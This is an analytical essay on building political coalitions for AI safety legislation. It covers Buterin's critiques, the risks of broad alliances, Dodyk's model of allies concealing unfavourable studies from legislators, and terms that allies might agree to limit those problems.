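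Vitalik Buterin makes a moral argument for breadth. In November he wrote that the Bay Area's AI thinkers had gone from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition". He thinks this shift explains both crude calls for American dominance and Plan C, in which careful companies race ahead to make AI safe. He holds that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a standard close to the Golden Rule. He adds that in the average conflict both sides may have good reason to think they are right, so a group that shows its opponents no mercy can do great harm while feeling justified.

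This historical claim needs more support than he gives it. He compares Scott Alexander's essays from the 2010s with his recent one, and the recent one with a post by a technology entrepreneur, but two writers are not enough to show how a whole community has changed. Many people in that community also spent 2026 doing the opposite, signing public letters and campaigning with unions and churches. His moral point does not depend on the history, though. A company that plans to build superintelligence first, for everyone's good, is asking billions of people to trust a decision they had no part in.

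### What people fear from breadth

Buterin has also criticised one of the broadest campaigns. According to *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026), he said in March that he no longer agreed with the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 he had given the institute a large amount of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, expecting it to raise at most $10 million to $25 million, but it raised about $500 million. He complained that the institute had moved from technical research on existential risks to political campaigning, and he feared that coordinated politics with so much money could cause a backlash and "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile".

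The institute replied that advanced AI was arriving quickly and somebody had to counter the technology companies' lobbying. That seems a fair answer about the money, since opponents of strict rules also have well-funded super PACs. There is no evidence yet for the authoritarian outcome, because Congress has not passed any of the measures the institute supports. Critics in the White House and Silicon Valley dismiss the institute's work as doomerism, which is a little evidence of a backlash, but they would probably dislike its aims whatever its budget.

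Buterin's two positions are compatible, because someone can want policy to take account of many people's interests and still distrust a wealthy organisation that assembles those people.

A more common fear is that each new ally will ask for a softer text until the law no longer prevents anything. But companies and governors, rather than unions or child-safety groups, pressed for the main cuts to the laws in California and New York. Campaigners weaken one another's positions more in statements, where they leave out whatever divides them. Campaigners would weaken a bill more if organisers required every group to agree, including groups whose support the bill did not need.

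Another fear is that AI safety will become one party's issue. *Politicizing Pluralism* argues that when the two American parties compete closely, interest groups have to align with one and prove their loyalty by taking positions on bills outside their own subject. A safety group that wanted favours from Democrats might end up endorsing bills on abortion or immigration, and Republicans would then stop listening to it. This prediction is about interest groups in general. Support for AI limits does not yet divide voters by party as climate policy does, since majorities of both Trump and Harris voters chose the restrictive option in the institute's poll. But the strictest federal bill has only progressive sponsors, which would be an early sign of a partisan divide if it continued.

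The best-supported fear about broad coalitions is that allies have different goals. In a comment on the essay by da Rui and Fournes, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other AI risks or grievances. This is one organiser's impression, but it fits the campaigns against nuclear testing and missile defence, where many people had little reason to continue once governments had dealt with their particular complaint.

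Some people who fear superintelligence would rather not ally with people worried about chatbots or electricity bills. They think only drastic measures, such as an international halt, would be enough, and that voters will accept a halt only if they understand what superintelligence is. In their view, time spent on those other issues delays that explanation. This is a reasonable objection to a campaign meant to teach people about the danger, but a weak one to an alliance for incident reporting, which people can support without understanding superintelligence.

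Violence is a less frequent worry but could do more damage. PauseAI refuses to ally with groups it expects to foster violence, and da Rui and Fournes treat any association with violent activists as potentially catastrophic for the movement. They present no data on how often this has happened or how much damage it does. In the radical-flank experiments, moderates gained support when others in the movement used radical tactics, which partly counters this worry. But the two groups in those experiments were separate, and a moderate group that had signed a joint statement with a violent one could not expect the same result.

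### How allies can hide bad news

A coalition can also mislead the people it lobbies. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) uses a formal model to show how two groups that agree on a proposal may have less reason to reveal its faults.

Suppose a legislator thinks a proposed safety rule has a 25% chance of working. A favourable study would raise that to 60%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 10%. Dodyk uses these numbers to illustrate the model. Suppose the legislator will adopt the rule if its chance of working is above 50%.

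If two rival groups each study their own proposal, a legislator who sees a favourable study can trust the 60% chance it implies. If the groups work together on one proposal, they can commission a second study when the first is unfavourable, and show only the second if it is favourable. The legislator cannot tell whether an unfavourable study exists, because studies cost money and the groups might have stopped after one. A careful legislator who knows the groups could try twice would put the chance at about 51%, which is just enough to adopt the rule. If the groups did hide an unfavourable study, the true chance is only 33%.

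Coalitions do not always make things worse in the model. If the legislator required a chance above 60%, one favourable study would not be enough. The groups would have to combine two, which would raise the chance to about 87% and leave the legislator better informed than if neither group had done a study. Allies are tempted to hide evidence when a little favourable information is enough to win and their aims differ only moderately.

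Dodyk's model is theoretical, and no case in the AI debate shows allies suppressing a study. But AI coalitions can create the conditions it describes. If a safety group and an AI company have endorsed an audit scheme, a trial audit that misses a dangerous model would embarrass both. The safety group would then have a reason to withhold a result that, before the alliance, it would probably have published right away.

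### Practices that limit the damage

Allies can reduce several of these problems by agreeing on terms before they start. The table lists four hypothetical terms for allies who back an incident-reporting bill.

| Practice | What the allies might agree | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Single-issue pact | We support this bill together and take no joint position on anything else. | Partisan sorting, and disputes over a ban or open weights |
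| Written scope | We stop supporting the bill if it loses whistleblower protection or overrides stricter state laws. | Dilution |
| Public disagreement | Any member may publish its objections and its evidence at any time. | Hidden bad news, and confusion about what members want |
| Exit terms | A member may leave after three days' notice, and the others will then remove its name. | Sudden collapse, and association with violence |

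The evidence for these practices comes from cases, not controlled comparisons. The opponents of the 2025 moratorium followed the single-issue rule without writing it down. The AFL-CIO and the Republican governors disagreed about the rest of the budget bill, so asking them for a joint position on it would have prevented a coalition. A drawback of single-issue pacts is that members have no duty to help one another next time.

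If the moratorium's opponents had listed in writing the least they would accept before Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn offered their compromise, they could have answered within hours, and a better offer would have been less likely to divide them. They would have needed to keep the list private, because Cruz could have used it to see which concession would win over which member.

A coalition needs a way to decide whether an amendment is acceptable. Convergence, a magazine for social movement organisers, lists common methods, including unanimous consent, a simple majority, a two-thirds majority, and a delegate who consults every partner. It advises that a clear and consistent process matters more than which one the allies choose. For an AI bill the choice also matters, because unanimity lets the least committed member block any compromise, while a majority can put a group's name on a text it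 opposes. A workable mixture would let a delegate handle tactics and small changes, but require each member's consent before its name appeared on a changed bill.

Public disagreement is the least burdensome of the four practices and probably the most neglected. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's separate statement on the Pro-Human AI Declaration is a good example, because a legislator could see what the unions supported and what they would ask for next. Opponents will quote such disagreements and may persuade a wavering legislator that the alliance is weak. But they would find the disagreements eventually, and members who have never concealed their aims are harder to embarrass. If members really do publish unfavourable evidence, they also remove most of the advantage that allies get from hiding it in Dodyk's model.

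Exit terms matter most when the allies include companies. Requiring members to give notice before leaving would not have kept BP in the US Climate Action Partnership, but it gives the remaining members time to withdraw concessions they made only for the departing member. An alliance with an AI company could go further and state which clauses it will withdraw if the company leaves.

Organisers sometimes need to remove a member. PauseAI's national chapters work under a charter and a code of conduct, and the global organisation can revoke a chapter's licence to use the name. This suits a federation whose members share a brand, but a teachers' union would not accept that control from an AI safety group. Looser alliances can therefore only reserve the right to announce that a member no longer belongs.

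A pact can't make allies care about a cause after they have got what they wanted, but an organiser can at least ask members early, in private, whether they would stay in the coalition if the bill passed in its weakest acceptable form. If only the safety groups would stay, they should get as much as they can into the first bill, or include a date by which Congress must review it.
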